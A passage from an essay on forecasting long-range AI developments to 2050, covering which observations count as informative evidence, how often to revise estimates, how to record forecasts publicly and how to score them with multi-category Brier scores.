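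A cap on chips agreed only by the United States and China would fall short of the 90% threshold unless their combined share of AI computing power grew. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Revenue is more useful here than in a forecast of catastrophe, because cognitive work is much closer to what customers pay for. McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters ranked deep learning revenue third among the questions they rated, whereas the adversarial collaboration found that near-term economic effects weren't strong points of disagreement. Both projects were about harm from AI, which revenue affects only indirectly.

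### Observations that look informative

A company's stated goals are usually poor evidence. In Heuer's worked example, the question is whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, because Saddam might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be better evidence, since Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning to retaliate. Similarly, Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years barely changes the forecast for uploads, because a start-up seeking investors might announce such a plan in almost any future. Data from a complete scan of a mouse brain would be better evidence, because it would be much harder to produce without real progress.

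A demonstration is weak evidence without a test on new cases. A developer can film a robot's one success in fifty attempts, or train a simulated fly to play a single song. Outsiders need to choose the test cases after the developer has finished training the system.

A machine's claim to be conscious has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Language models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, so a model could make the claim whether or not it had any experience. A denial is equally uninformative, because developers can train a model to deny being conscious. Neither the claim nor the denial affects a forecast of cognitive capacity.

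Surveys of a company's own staff also deserve caution. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used a survey about how its models were being used, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

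A lack of evidence for a development matters only if the forecaster would expect to see some if the development were happening. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer points out that India had reason to hide its preparations, so seeing none was weak evidence that no test was coming. AI companies also keep their newest models internal for a time, so a laboratory could have a model with an unfamiliar design in a year when no public model has one.

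### How often to revise

Accurate forecasters tend to revise often and by small amounts, while less skilled forecasters tend to re-enter their old estimates or make rare, large changes. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. Training seems to help. According to Scientific American, about half of the participants were randomly chosen to receive an hour of training, and they made smaller, more frequent revisions and were more accurate.

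The forecasters who moved in small steps were also better from the start, so small steps won't fix a bad first estimate. Much less relevant news arrives each week for a 2050 forecast than for a question about next month's election. Checking the signposts every three months would be enough, since Epoch AI estimates chip sales by quarter. The forecaster could rebuild the whole probability tree once a year, and immediately after any observation with a ratio above 3 or below a third.

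A forecast can change just because less time remains before 2050. At the base rate given earlier for new AI designs, the chance of one appearing by 2050 is 29%. After 12 years without one, the chance falls to 16%, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their estimate of the rate.

If a forecaster expects the next revisions to raise the estimate on average, the estimate is already too low. In the employee test, B sees a 37.5% chance that the estimate will rise to 65% and a 62.5% chance that it will fall to 17%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates average 35%, which matches B's present estimate, as it should.

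### Recording a forecast that others can score

A dated public record should contain:

- the exact question, the unit of capacity, the classification rule and the rule for hybrids;
- a probability for each of the seven categories, adding up to 100%;
- the deadline, threshold and data source for each signpost, with the name of someone who will judge unclear cases;
- two forecasts for each signpost, one if it happens and one if it doesn't.

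The last item lets readers work out the likelihood ratios themselves. The entry for the mouse would be a 17% probability for uploads if the mouse appears by 2040 and 1.1% if it doesn't. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts four of McCaslin and colleagues' questions in this form.

The record should also name the edition of the data and include a copy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had older values, and all 14 estimates changed somewhat. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its capabilities index in November 2026. Without a fixed edition, a revision to the data could push an indicator across a threshold even if the AI systems stayed the same.

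The Brier score extends to seven categories if the forecaster squares the error for each one and adds up the results. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On the assessors' invented numbers, they would score as follows:

| Form that leads in 2050 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model systems | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| Unenhanced humans | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Giving every category the same probability would score 0.86 in either case. The record should include the version of the score used, because the version in Atanasov and colleagues' tournament gives 0.5 for a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question, twice what the single-probability version gives. The tournament also scored each forecast daily until the forecaster changed it, then averaged the daily scores. Scoring a 2050 forecast this way once a year would reward someone who had the right answer in 2030 more than someone who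 switched to it in 2049.

Nobody can calculate those scores until the end of 2050, but forecasts about the signposts can be scored by 2030. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) proposes another measure for long-range questions, reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements. It gives a result within weeks, but it could reward someone for predicting a shared mistake. Someone could also be right about the 2030 signposts, such as chip sales and household robots, and still be wrong about which minds will lead 20 years later. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a good record on its 2030 questions should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.
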